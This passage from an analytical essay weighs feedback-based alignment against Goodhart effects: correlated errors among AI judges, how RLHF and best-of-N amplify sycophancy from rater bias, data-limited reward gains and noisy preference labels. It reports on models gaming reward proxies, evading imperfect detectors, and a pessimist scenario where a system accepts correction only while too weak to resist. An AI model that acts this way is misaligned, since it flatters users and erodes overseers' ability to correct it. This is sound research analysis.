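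A single score also measures only one combination of the weights, cᵀw. The filter can't detect changes that leave cᵀw the same, so random errors in those directions build up without limit. With independent noise in two or more weights, the equation for Perrier's steady-state filter has no solution, so the filter does not exist. Developers could ignore many of the undetected changes if they don't affect behaviour, but they would need a separate measurement for each kind of behaviour that matters.

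Perrier expects the criticism that language models are too large and nonlinear for control theory, and replies that the field includes tools for uncertain systems and approximate solutions. Perrier also addresses the criticism that models will exploit any precise objective, answering that this problem affects every method based on optimization and that robust control can prepare for the worst case. But robust control starts from a bound on how wrong the designer's model of the system could be. If developers knew that their toxicity scorer was never off by more than two points, they could guarantee a result within about two points of the target. Nobody has established such a bound for human ratings of a language model's values.

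### Measuring the distance from the target

The main objection to Millidge's essay, raised by one reader, is that developers have only a vague idea of what they are aiming for and no reliable way to tell how close a model is to it. If they had a reliable measure, they could train the model to reduce the measured distance. With an imperfect one, the model would learn to satisfy the measure instead, and feedback could not prevent this because a controller can be no more accurate than its measurements.

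The reply goes too far in suggesting that a good measure would make control theory unnecessary. Training a model to reduce a measured distance is itself a feedback process, as Amo Alonso and Pavone point out, and a model that keeps changing would need this training repeatedly. The reply's point about measurement still holds. In the self-improvement example, feedback makes the starting point almost irrelevant, but the result depends on the sensor. The example has the same growth rate and gain as the earlier unstable loop, so a constant sensor bias would leave the model off target by twice the bias.

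Another reader thought that Millidge had misread the pessimists by taking their main worry to be that small errors grow. On this reader's account, they expect the first system to have the wrong goals already and to accept correction only while it is too weak to gain from resisting. Its good behaviour in tests would then be weak evidence of how a stronger successor would behave.

The case for feedback is stronger where developers can measure a failure well. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can detect. It describes even these tests as only proxies for misalignment in real use, and cautions that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

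### More sensors, and the errors they share

A supporter of continual feedback can answer that developers should use more and better sensors. If ten sensors make independent errors, averaging them cuts the noise variance to a tenth. This would lower the best achievable variance from 2.56 to 1.31 in the loop with variances of 1 and 4.

AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers, offer a cheap way to add sensors, but their errors are not independent. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the standard formula for the variance of an average of J judges, each with error variance σ², whose errors have an average correlation of ρ:

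variance of the average error = σ² · (1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J)

The first term shrinks as J grows, but the second approaches ρ, so the variance never falls below ρσ². Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges built from five small open models. At that correlation, the ten judges carry about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, and an unlimited number would carry less than five independent ones. In the loop, ten sensors with this correlation would lower the variance to 1.68 instead of 1.31.

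More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each judged 91% to 93% of pairs correctly, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) had already found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. When Hossain and colleagues added five small, weaker models to six leading ones, the group went from being equivalent to 1.9 independent judges to 3.8. However, the mixed group's majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models from different companies.

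An error that all the sensors share is harder to deal with, because the scores may contain no sign of it. Suppose every judge gives answer A eight points and answer B six. Answer A may really be two points better, or both answers may deserve seven, with every judge overrating A by one point and underrating B by one. The scores are the same in both cases, and the judges agree completely. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that, without outside evidence or further assumptions, no analysis of the judges' scores can separate a shared error from true quality.

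If several models accept both a statement and its negation, they must all be wrong about one of the two. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses such cases to calculate a lower bound on shared error without knowing the right answers. But this method cannot detect a false belief that the models all hold consistently, because it produces no contradictions.

Developers therefore need some sensors that work differently. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing a judge with an exact checker, since the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) finds that using larger or more varied judges does not remove their shared blind spot when checking an answer is harder than producing a plausible one. It recommends making the judge commit to its own answer before it uses the model's. Amo Alonso and Pavone describe probes that inspect a model's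 activations, which could provide another independent source of evidence. However, these probes learn from labelled examples, so they can learn the same errors if the labels come from the same raters.

Exact checkers exist for much of mathematics and programming, but not for questions such as whether advice is good or a safety argument is sound. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research involves many tasks that lack such checkers. If AI systems did the research, people and AI reviewers could miss the same errors and wrongly conclude that the next model was aligned. Conitzer adds that if people hand the whole process to an automated alignment researcher and give no further input, the outcome depends entirely on whether that first combined system is aligned. The loop would still make corrections, but its designers would again be relying on a perfect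 launch.

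## The view that stronger correction copies the raters' errors

The case for continual feedback depends on measurements staying trustworthy while developers act on them. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people trying to control something, a remark now known as *Goodhart's law*. For language models, the pattern is that highly rated answers are usually good, and the pressure is training a model to earn high ratings.

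### Noise, extremes and bias

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish several mechanisms. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, so picking the highest proxy score also tends to pick a large error. Suppose true quality and noise are independent and each has a variance of 1. The best of 10 responses then scores about 2.2 points above average on the proxy, of which 1.1 points are real. For the best of 100, the figures are 3.5 and 1.8. Half of the apparent gain is always noise, but the real gain keeps growing with the number of responses. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount the scores.

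In *extremal* Goodhart, selection pushes the system into a region where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge may work well in ordinary weather but read too low in a storm that exceeds its design limits. Discounting readings from ordinary weather can't correct this error, because those readings contain no sign of it.

The other two variants are *causal* and *adversarial*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses answer length to illustrate the causal variant. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the language model can then write longer answers that are no more informative. In the adversarial variant, another agent manipulates the proxy for its own ends.

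The damage done by the gap between proxy and goal depends on how often the gap is very large. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the strong form depends on the tail of the error distribution, and that long tails make it more likely.

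A rater's preference for agreement is a systematic error rather than noise, and it can affect ordinary answers as well as extreme ones. Even when raters make this error, the reward model may predict their choices correctly.

### How optimization magnifies a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues give the sharpest formal account of what happens next. They start from the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which gives each response a weight of e^(β·r̂). Let g be any measurable feature of a response. For sycophancy, g is 1 if the response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The average of g after correction is E₀[g·e^(β·r̂)]/Z, where E₀ is an average over the starting model's responses and Z is E₀[e^(β·r̂)]. Subtracting the starting average E₀[g] gives

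change in average g = Cov₀(g, e^(β·r̂)) / Z

The covariance is positive if responses with the feature tend to have larger weights e^(β·r̂) than responses without it. Optimization then makes the feature more common, whether or not anyone wanted it.

Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false belief in 20% of its responses and corrects the user in the rest. If all agreeing responses score 0.5 points higher than corrections, the odds of agreement grow by a factor of e^(0.5β). The table compares this case with one where agreeing responses score higher by a smaller margin and one where corrections score higher.

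| Reward for agreeing, relative to correcting | Agreement at β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 higher | 29% | 65% | 97% |
| 0.05 higher | 21% | 23% | 29% |
| 0.5 lower | 13% | 3% | 0.2% |

The harm depends only on the product of β and the gap, so a bias one tenth as large causes the same harm when the correction is ten times as strong. Unlike the two-degree error in the thermostat example, this error keeps growing as the correction gets stronger, and agreement approaches 100%.

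In the last row, the same mechanism removes sycophancy. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI evaluation, therefore interprets the result to mean that whether RLHF makes models more or less sycophantic depends on bias in the comparisons.

Amplification also depends on the starting model. If that model almost never agrees with a false belief, the covariance is close to zero, and Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model confident in its own knowledge effectively avoids amplification. But strong optimization can weaken this protection. With a gap of 0.5, a model that starts out agreeing 0.1% of the time would agree 0.7% of the time at β = 4 and 13% of the time at β = 10.

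The change in agreement can even reverse direction as β grows, because the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose corrections always score one point and agreeing responses score zero, except for one in a hundred that scores three. Agreement falls from 20% to 10% at β = 1, but rises to 51% at β = 3 and 88% at β = 4. A developer who tested only weak optimization would conclude that the reward model discouraged sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues construct the opposite case, in which a few very high-scoring corrections eventually outweigh the agreeing responses.

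Best-of-N has its own version of the formula. Let U be the share of the starting model's responses that score no higher than a given response. Then

change in average g = N · Cov₀(g, U^(N−1))

This formula depends only on how the responses rank, so the size of the reward gap between them makes no difference. If all corrections earned the same reward and all agreeing responses earned 0.01 points more, agreement would rise from 20% to 59% with N = 4 and to 97% with N = 16. Under RLHF with β = 4, the same gap would raise it to only 20.6%.

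### From ratings to a reward gap

The reward gap has to come from somewhere, and Shapira and colleagues trace it to one kind of comparison, between a response that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. They call these *mixed pairs*. For each mixed pair, let P be the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing response. The bias statistic is

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs

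If the Bradley–Terry model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly and the developer has unlimited data, B equals the difference in average reward between agreeing and correcting responses. Raters need to choose the agreeing response only 62% of the time to produce the difference of 0.5 in the example.

B measures a preference for whatever the user believes. It can be positive for users on both sides of an issue, so a developer cannot remove this bias by balancing the dataset between the two sides.

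Agreeing responses can earn less reward on average than corrections even if raters prefer them in most comparisons, because log-odds give great weight to lopsided results. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the remaining tenth are so bad that they lose 99% of the time. Agreeing responses still win 54% of all comparisons. But the ordinary ones contribute 0.9 × 0.41 to B and the bad ones contribute 0.1 × (−4.60), so B is about −0.09, which means the reward model gives agreeing responses a lower average score.

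This offers little protection in practice. Average reward determines the direction of change only when optimization is weak, which in this example means β below about 0.1. Stronger optimization drops the bad agreeing responses and keeps the ordinary agreeing ones, which score higher than corrections. Agreement would rise from 20% of responses to 25% at β = 1 and 53% at β = 4.

Real preferences rarely fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly, but Shapira and colleagues prove that the average reward gap is still at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the fitted probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If these probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, a B of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least about 0.28. A smaller B might not guarantee a positive gap. In one constructed set of four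 responses, B is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

All of this shows what a bias would do if raters had one. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for one in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. They used GPT-4 to label each pair of responses on 23 features, then predicted the workers' choices from the labels. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. Truthful responses were also more likely to be chosen.

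In a newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated right agreement from wrong agreement by using an AI grader to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each response went along with it. They applied this method to HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, which collects votes from people using a public website, and Community Alignment, which collects choices from annotators in five countries. The table gives the chance that the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the chance that it was the less agreeable one.

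| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6% | +14.5% | +3.4% |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6% | +14.2% | +23.4% |
| Community Alignment | +1.5% | +4.1% | −2.3% |

The overall preference is weak, and much of it comes from cases in which the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters generally like flattery. A reward model could still learn from those cases to reward agreement, and then reward it when the user is wrong too.

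A weak preference can also matter under strong optimization. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won 59% of comparisons in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. These rates correspond to reward gaps of roughly 0.36 and 0.10. If even the smaller gap held for false beliefs, the 20% share in the earlier example would double by β = 10.

### Users who rate their own conversations

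Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour answers that agree with the user. Raters may choose the answer that feels more supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may choose the answer they believe, which will agree with the user whenever they share the user's mistake. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses, as happened with the ChatGPT reactions that OpenAI added to its training signals in 2025. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic models when users rate their own conversations than when independent raters do.

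The figures for invalid moral claims partly fit this conjecture. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement. But the three datasets also differ in their raters, instructions and mix of claims, which could also explain the result.

Independent raters would not remove the problem entirely. Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they showed crowdworkers a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception and another that explained the mistake. The workers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up. They usually chose the truthful answer, but less reliably for the harder misconceptions. Anthropic's preference model for Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, scored the answer that agreed with the misconception higher for 45% of the hardest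 ones.

### Raters under strain

Raters could also share errors that favor properties other than agreement with the user. Casper and colleagues mention annotators who must select text that satisfies certain constraints and come to prefer evasive answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a less obvious source of error, the raters' condition while they work. They hypothesize that people under sustained stress, for example from reading disturbing material, come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation.

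In their model, if a fraction f of ratings comes from people in such a state, and the state shifts their chance of choosing a certain kind of answer by δ, the overall preference shifts by f·δ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%. The reward gap then grows by ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12, and at β = 10 the odds of that kind of answer rise by a factor of 3.3. These values are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

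More raters would not reduce the shift, and raters who share working conditions could make it harder to notice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk consider 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the ratings within a group. These raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. An estimate of a preference near 50% based on their ratings would have a standard error of about seven percentage points, so a three-point shift would be too small to detect but would still affect the reward model.

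The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from people who rank chatbot answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters' preference for validation grows with their cumulative exposure to distressing content. Only companies with records of individual raters could check this. If ratings stayed stable over time after accounting for changes in topics, models and instructions, the hypothesis would lose support.

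### Does behaviour follow the gap?

Shapira and colleagues measured reward gaps on factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For example, one user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and guesses that it can. For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses supporting the user and 64 correcting the user, then scored the responses with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the supporting responses had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for three reward models with about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters.

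They then split the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to a different language model. A larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less sycophantic where it had favoured correction. Some match was likely because the same reward model sorted the prompts and chose the answers. The more informative result is that gaps measured on one model's responses predicted the direction of change in another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

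The measured gaps may partly reflect style, because the instruction to support the user could have produced warmer or more confident writing, and the experiment did not control for length or tone. The reward models were also smaller than many that companies use.

Results from a production system were mixed. When Sharma and colleagues used Claude 2's preference model to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the selected answers agreed less with users' mistaken beliefs and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated users' mistakes more often as training went on, and its feedback on users' writing depended more on whether the users liked the text. Both results are consistent with the covariance formula, in which the change depends on the starting model and the prompts as well as the reward.

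Bhattacharjee and colleagues observed amplification during training, using an AI judge in place of human raters. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, they trained one copy of a small Llama model with a rubric that emphasized it and another with a rubric that emphasized its opposite. The rubric for supportiveness, for instance, penalized responses that challenged the user's position. On average, models trained with the first rubric agreed inappropriately more often than models trained with the opposite one. The difference was 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000. It grew with optimization, as the theory predicts, but was small even though the values were chosen to produce it. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased inappropriate agreement and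 others reduced it.

Some sycophancy may not come from ratings. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) finds that language models also change their answers to match sources other than the user. When a user and an outside source back different wrong answers, the models choose the outside source's answer more often. They may therefore give too much weight to anything in the prompt, rather than specifically seek approval. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before its reinforcement learning began, which suggests that some of it comes from earlier stages of training.

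### A minimal penalty, and its detector

If a reward gap drives the change, developers could subtract it. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result, measured by KL divergence, that agrees with false beliefs no more often than the starting model did. They prove that there is exactly one, and that developers can obtain it by deducting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that agrees with a false belief:

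λ = (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(β·r̂) over the starting model's agreeing and correcting responses. In the 20% example, λ is 0.5 at every β, which exactly cancels the lead and keeps agreement at 20%. The penalty leaves the relative odds among corrections unchanged, so the model can still learn which corrections are clearer or more helpful. The penalty prevents sycophancy from increasing but does not remove the sycophancy already in the starting model.

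A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. They have not tested either version in training, but they cite an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

To apply the penalty, developers must know which beliefs are false and which responses agree with them. They can look up whether muscle turns into fat, but many prompts concern questions without an agreed answer. Agreement can also be hard to recognize, since a response may endorse a belief by leaving something out. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to make errors, and warn that a model could learn to exploit those errors.

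In the example, this could happen quickly. Suppose the detector consistently misses one in ten agreeing responses, perhaps those that endorse the belief only by implication. The missed responses make up 2% of the starting model's responses and keep their half-point lead. With the penalty in place, total agreement is 21% at β = 1 and 29% at β = 4, but 80% at β = 10, where the detector misses nearly all of the agreeing responses. Even an unlimited penalty on the detected responses would reduce agreement at β = 10 only to 79%.

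## The view that the limit is set by the amount of data

Most of Shapira and colleagues' calculations assume unlimited comparisons, so that the reward model learns the raters' preferences exactly, but real datasets are finite. To a statistician, each comparison is weak evidence about which response is better, and the right strength of correction depends on how much evidence the developer has. The Kalman gain likewise gives more weight to a more accurate sensor. Aouad and colleagues turn this idea into a formula for how far RLHF can improve a model.

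### A budget cap and a data cap

Aouad and colleagues imagine a large pool of possible responses, each with a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any given response suits a particular prompt with probability p, so a larger p means that comparisons collected for one prompt help more with others. The developer collects M comparisons and then picks a corrected model whose divergence from the starting model is at most K nats. The starting model knows nothing about the rewards, so its responses are average. The gain over that average obeys

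gain in true reward ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Suppose σ = 1 and p = 0.01. With M = 10,000 comparisons, ln(1 + 2pM) is about 5.3, which caps the gain at 3.26 standard deviations. With a million comparisons, the cap rises to 4.45 and the largest useful divergence budget to 9.9 nats. A larger budget cannot raise the cap, because the amount of data is then the tighter limit.

The budget cap, σ√(2K), comes from a limit on how far a change in probabilities can move an average. By a standard inequality, a model that has moved K nats gains at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive number t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh (2024) had already proved this cap, in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, for all rewards whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. No algorithm can exceed the cap, though heavier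 tails add a term proportional to K.

Best-of-N comes fairly close to the cap. Mroueh shows that best-of-N moves a model by at most ln N − (N − 1)/N nats, which is about 3.6 nats for N = 100. The cap is then 2.69 standard deviations, and the best of 100 normal draws averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. By the same formula, the useful budgets in the example correspond to N of about 540 and 54,000. With a hundred times as much data, it is therefore useful to take a hundred times as many draws, but the cap on the gain rises by only 37%.

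The data cap exists because the comparisons cover a limited number of responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about any other response, so picking an uncompared one gives an average reward. Even if the data revealed the exact reward of every compared response, the model could only pick the best of about 2pM candidates. The expected best of that many normal draws is at most σ√(2·ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean. In the example with 10,000 comparisons, there are about 200 candidates, and the expected best is about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean.

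### Why random mistakes leave the formula intact

The formula contains no term for raters' mistakes. The data cap holds even if the model has perfect knowledge of every compared response, so noisy labels cannot raise the gain above it. Aouad and colleagues show that a gain of the same form is still achievable with noisy labels.

Their design uses only about √(2M) responses and compares every pair once. A million comparisons cover 1,414 responses, each compared with the 1,413 others, and a response's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. Under Bradley–Terry noise any single result is unreliable, but independent mistakes mostly cancel in the share. If a response whose reward is one standard deviation higher wins 73% of comparisons, the remaining noise in an average response's score amounts to an error of about 0.06 standard deviations in its reward. With noisier raters, it takes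 more data for the mistakes to cancel, but the gain still grows with M in the same way.

Concentrating the comparisons on fewer responses leaves fewer to choose from, which limits the gain. For large budgets and datasets, the design achieves a gain of about σ√(2·min{K, ln(p√(2M))}). Since ln √M is half of ln M, the data part of this gain slowly approaches the cap divided by √2 as M grows. In the example with a million comparisons, only about 14 of the 1,414 responses suit a given prompt, and the best of 14 lies 1.7 standard deviations above the mean, far below the cap of 4.45.

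### Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues replaced human raters with a 70-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores served as the true reward and determined the labels. They took 1,000 public prompts, sampled 600 responses to each from a small Qwen model and formed 300 pairs per prompt. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. Each proxy ranked 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They measured the highest average true reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192.

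In theory, this peak should grow with √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation across ten dataset sizes. Curves based on √M and M explained only 80% and 57%, so the experiment rules out such fast growth. A curve based on ln M did almost as well, at 99.0%, although √(ln M) fitted significantly better for the two larger proxies. Across all the runs with exact labels, the √(ln M) curve explained 97.0% to 99.2% of the variation. Some of these runs used a second method, which reweighted the responses by e^(β·r̂), as in the exact solution for RLHF.

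For the noisy runs, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The curve still explained 94.7% to 96.3% of the variation. They ran this test only on the two smaller proxies, and for the smallest one they could not distinguish √(ln M) from ln M. They suspect that results from noisy labels follow the predicted pattern cleanly only in larger datasets.

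The good fit concerns the shape of the curve, and because a and b were free to vary, a developer cannot use it to choose the budget K. Aouad and colleagues also found the best N for each proxy using the true reward, which developers cannot observe. The test prompts were new, so the proxies had not been trained on comparisons of the responses they ranked. The theory assumes that nothing is known about such responses, but the proxies could generalize from similar ones. The theory represents this generalization only loosely, through p. The result is therefore better evidence for a regular pattern than for the proof's explanation of it.

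### What flipped labels cost

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analyse a simpler kind of noise, in which every label has the same probability ε of being the reverse of the rater's true preference. If raters truly prefer response A with probability P, the labels favour A with probability

½ + (1 − 2ε) · (P − ½)

Flips therefore shrink the lead over 50% by a factor of 1 − 2ε. When 25% of labels are flipped, a true preference of 90% appears as 70%, and when 40% are flipped, it appears as 58%. The uncertainty of an estimate falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead one fifth as large requires 25 times as many labels.

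| Flip rate ε | Remaining signal, 1 − 2ε | Labels needed, relative to clean data |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 times |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.1 | 100 times |

The second row may be realistic. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites concerns that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noise. At 50%, the labels contain no signal, so no number of them would be enough.

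Chowdhury and colleagues also correct the training loss for the flips. They work with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model. Let ℓ(A over B) be the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to A winning. For a label that favours A, the corrected loss is

[(1 − ε) · ℓ(A over B) − ε · ℓ(B over A)] / (1 − 2ε)

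Suppose the rater really preferred A. The label favours A with probability 1 − ε and B with probability ε. When we average the corrected loss over these two cases, the terms in ℓ(B over A) cancel. The coefficients of ℓ(A over B) add up to (1 − ε)² − ε², which equals 1 − 2ε, so dividing by 1 − 2ε leaves the loss for a clean label. The division also magnifies random variation, which is why the correction does not reduce the number of labels in the table.

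In one test, Chowdhury and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using 10,000 pairs with 40% of the labels flipped. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the corrected version scored 0.99, the same as a model trained on clean labels. When they used the correction to train a reward model for RLHF instead, the final score rose from 0.78 to 0.94, below the 0.99 with clean labels.

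If fewer than 50% of labels are flipped at random, the better response stays ahead on average, even without a correction. Im and Li prove that if good and bad responses are easy to tell apart and the dataset is large enough, a model trained on flipped labels ranks almost all new pairs correctly. But the flips shrink the reward gaps. A 90% preference corresponds to a gap of 2.20 points, but with 25% flips an uncorrected reward model learns a gap of only 0.85. At the same β, the language model still moves towards the better response, but less than it would without the flips.

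Random flips can greatly reduce the effective number of labels while reducing quality only a little. As a rough illustration, suppose a million labels with 40% flips are as informative as 40,000 clean ones. The data cap in the earlier example would then fall by 18%, from 4.45 to 3.66 standard deviations.

### When the flip rate is unknown or uneven

The corrected loss requires the flip rate, which developers rarely know. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest tuning it by cross-validation. But even the true rate may not be enough. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) found this in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* when they trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on 19,852 comparisons, some with flipped labels. The table gives the percentage of responses that an AI judge preferred to those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels.

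| Training method | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Corrected loss with the true flip rate | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

The corrected loss undid only part of the damage from the flipped labels. This fits the theory, under which 19,852 labels with 30% flipped are only about as useful as 3,200 clean ones.

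The last two methods do not use a flip rate. PLC-DPO (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as partly correct, partly reversed and partly a tie, depending on how strongly it matches the preferences of the model being trained. RW-DPO, Luo and colleagues' method, gives full weight to labels that match the model's preferences and less weight to those that clearly contradict them. Neither method got worse as flips increased. Finding the flipped labels cannot fully explain this, because PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped pairs, and both methods also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added.

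Identifying individual flipped labels is hard in principle, because a rater who picks the lower-scoring response may have made a mistake or may be one of the minority who prefer it. Luo and colleagues prove that someone who knew the true rewards, and assumed each label had a 50% chance of being flipped, would misjudge 27% of labels on pairs whose rewards differ by one point and 5% on pairs whose rewards differ by three points.

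Flip rates also vary with what the raters are judging. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) models the chance of a flip as a function of the prompt and the two responses. If flips cluster around some feature, they change which preference the model learns as well as its apparent strength. Luo and colleagues simulated this by tying flips to a feature unrelated to true quality. The learned preference then pointed about 34 degrees away from the true one, compared with 9 degrees for clean labels. The corrected loss restored some of the preference's strength but left the angle at 34 degrees, and RW-DPO reduced it only to 32.

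RW-DPO and PLC-DPO can also fail when most raters make the same mistake. Both methods check each label against a model trained on the other labels, so the mistaken labels look reliable and the correct ones look flipped. Luo and colleagues' guarantee for RW-DPO therefore assumes that the first round of training points in nearly the right direction, and they warn that even a minority of feature-dependent flips can break this assumption.

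### Are the rewards and labels independent?

Aouad and colleagues' data cap is pessimistic in one respect. It assumes that the rewards of different responses are independent, so a comparison provides no information about any response outside it. Real responses share features, so a reward model that learns that raters dislike invented quotations can apply this to responses nobody has compared. Chowdhury and colleagues assume instead that a fixed number of features d determines the preferences. The error then shrinks in proportion to √(d/M) for every response at once, so with enough labels the amount of data is no longer the limit.

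Aouad and colleagues also assume that the developer chooses all the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards. Developers who repeat RLHF can choose new comparisons based on earlier ones, which can be far more efficient. With exact labels, an ordinary sorting procedure could rank about 60,000 responses instead of 1,414 using a million comparisons. About 600 of them would suit each prompt, and the best of those would lie about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean instead of 1.7. Aouad and colleagues leave this kind of data collection to future work.

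Dependence between labels, already seen in panels of AI judges, is a more serious problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Hossain and colleagues tested whether one set of responses was better than another, using samples of 100 pairs from one category of prompts. The difference was significant in 79% of samples when they treated all the votes as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation.

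The data cap grows so slowly with M that overcounting the labels changes it little. Shared errors do more harm because averaging, which lets noisy labels approach the cap, doesn't remove them. If raters have the same mistaken opinion of a response, all 1,413 of its comparisons are biased in the same direction, and its score converges to the wrong value.

### Errors that more labels do not remove

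Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, separate the two kinds of error when they combine many cheap AI labels with a few trusted human ones. For training on N cheap labels alone, the average squared error in each update is

B² + v/N

Here B is the labeller's bias and v is the variance of a single label's contribution. If v = 1 and B = 0.2, the squared error is 0.05 with 100 labels and 0.0401 with 10,000, and it never falls below 0.04. An unlimited number of these biased labels would therefore do no better than 25 unbiased labels with the same variance.

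The cheap, biased labels can still help. If the two kinds of label have unrelated random errors, the best combination of 25 trusted labels with unlimited biased ones gives each kind half the weight and reduces the squared error to 0.02. As the number of trusted labels grows, their weight approaches one. However, the method treats the trusted human labels as the truth, so it can't correct a bias that the human raters share.

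A shared error also lowers the cap on the gain by a fraction that does not depend on M. In the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, the error varied as much as quality but was unrelated to it. If all raters share such an error, selecting on their ratings gives at most 71% of the gain in quality that accurate ratings would allow. The cap falls from 3.26 to 2.30 with 10,000 comparisons and from 4.45 to 3.15 with a million, so more data still raises it.

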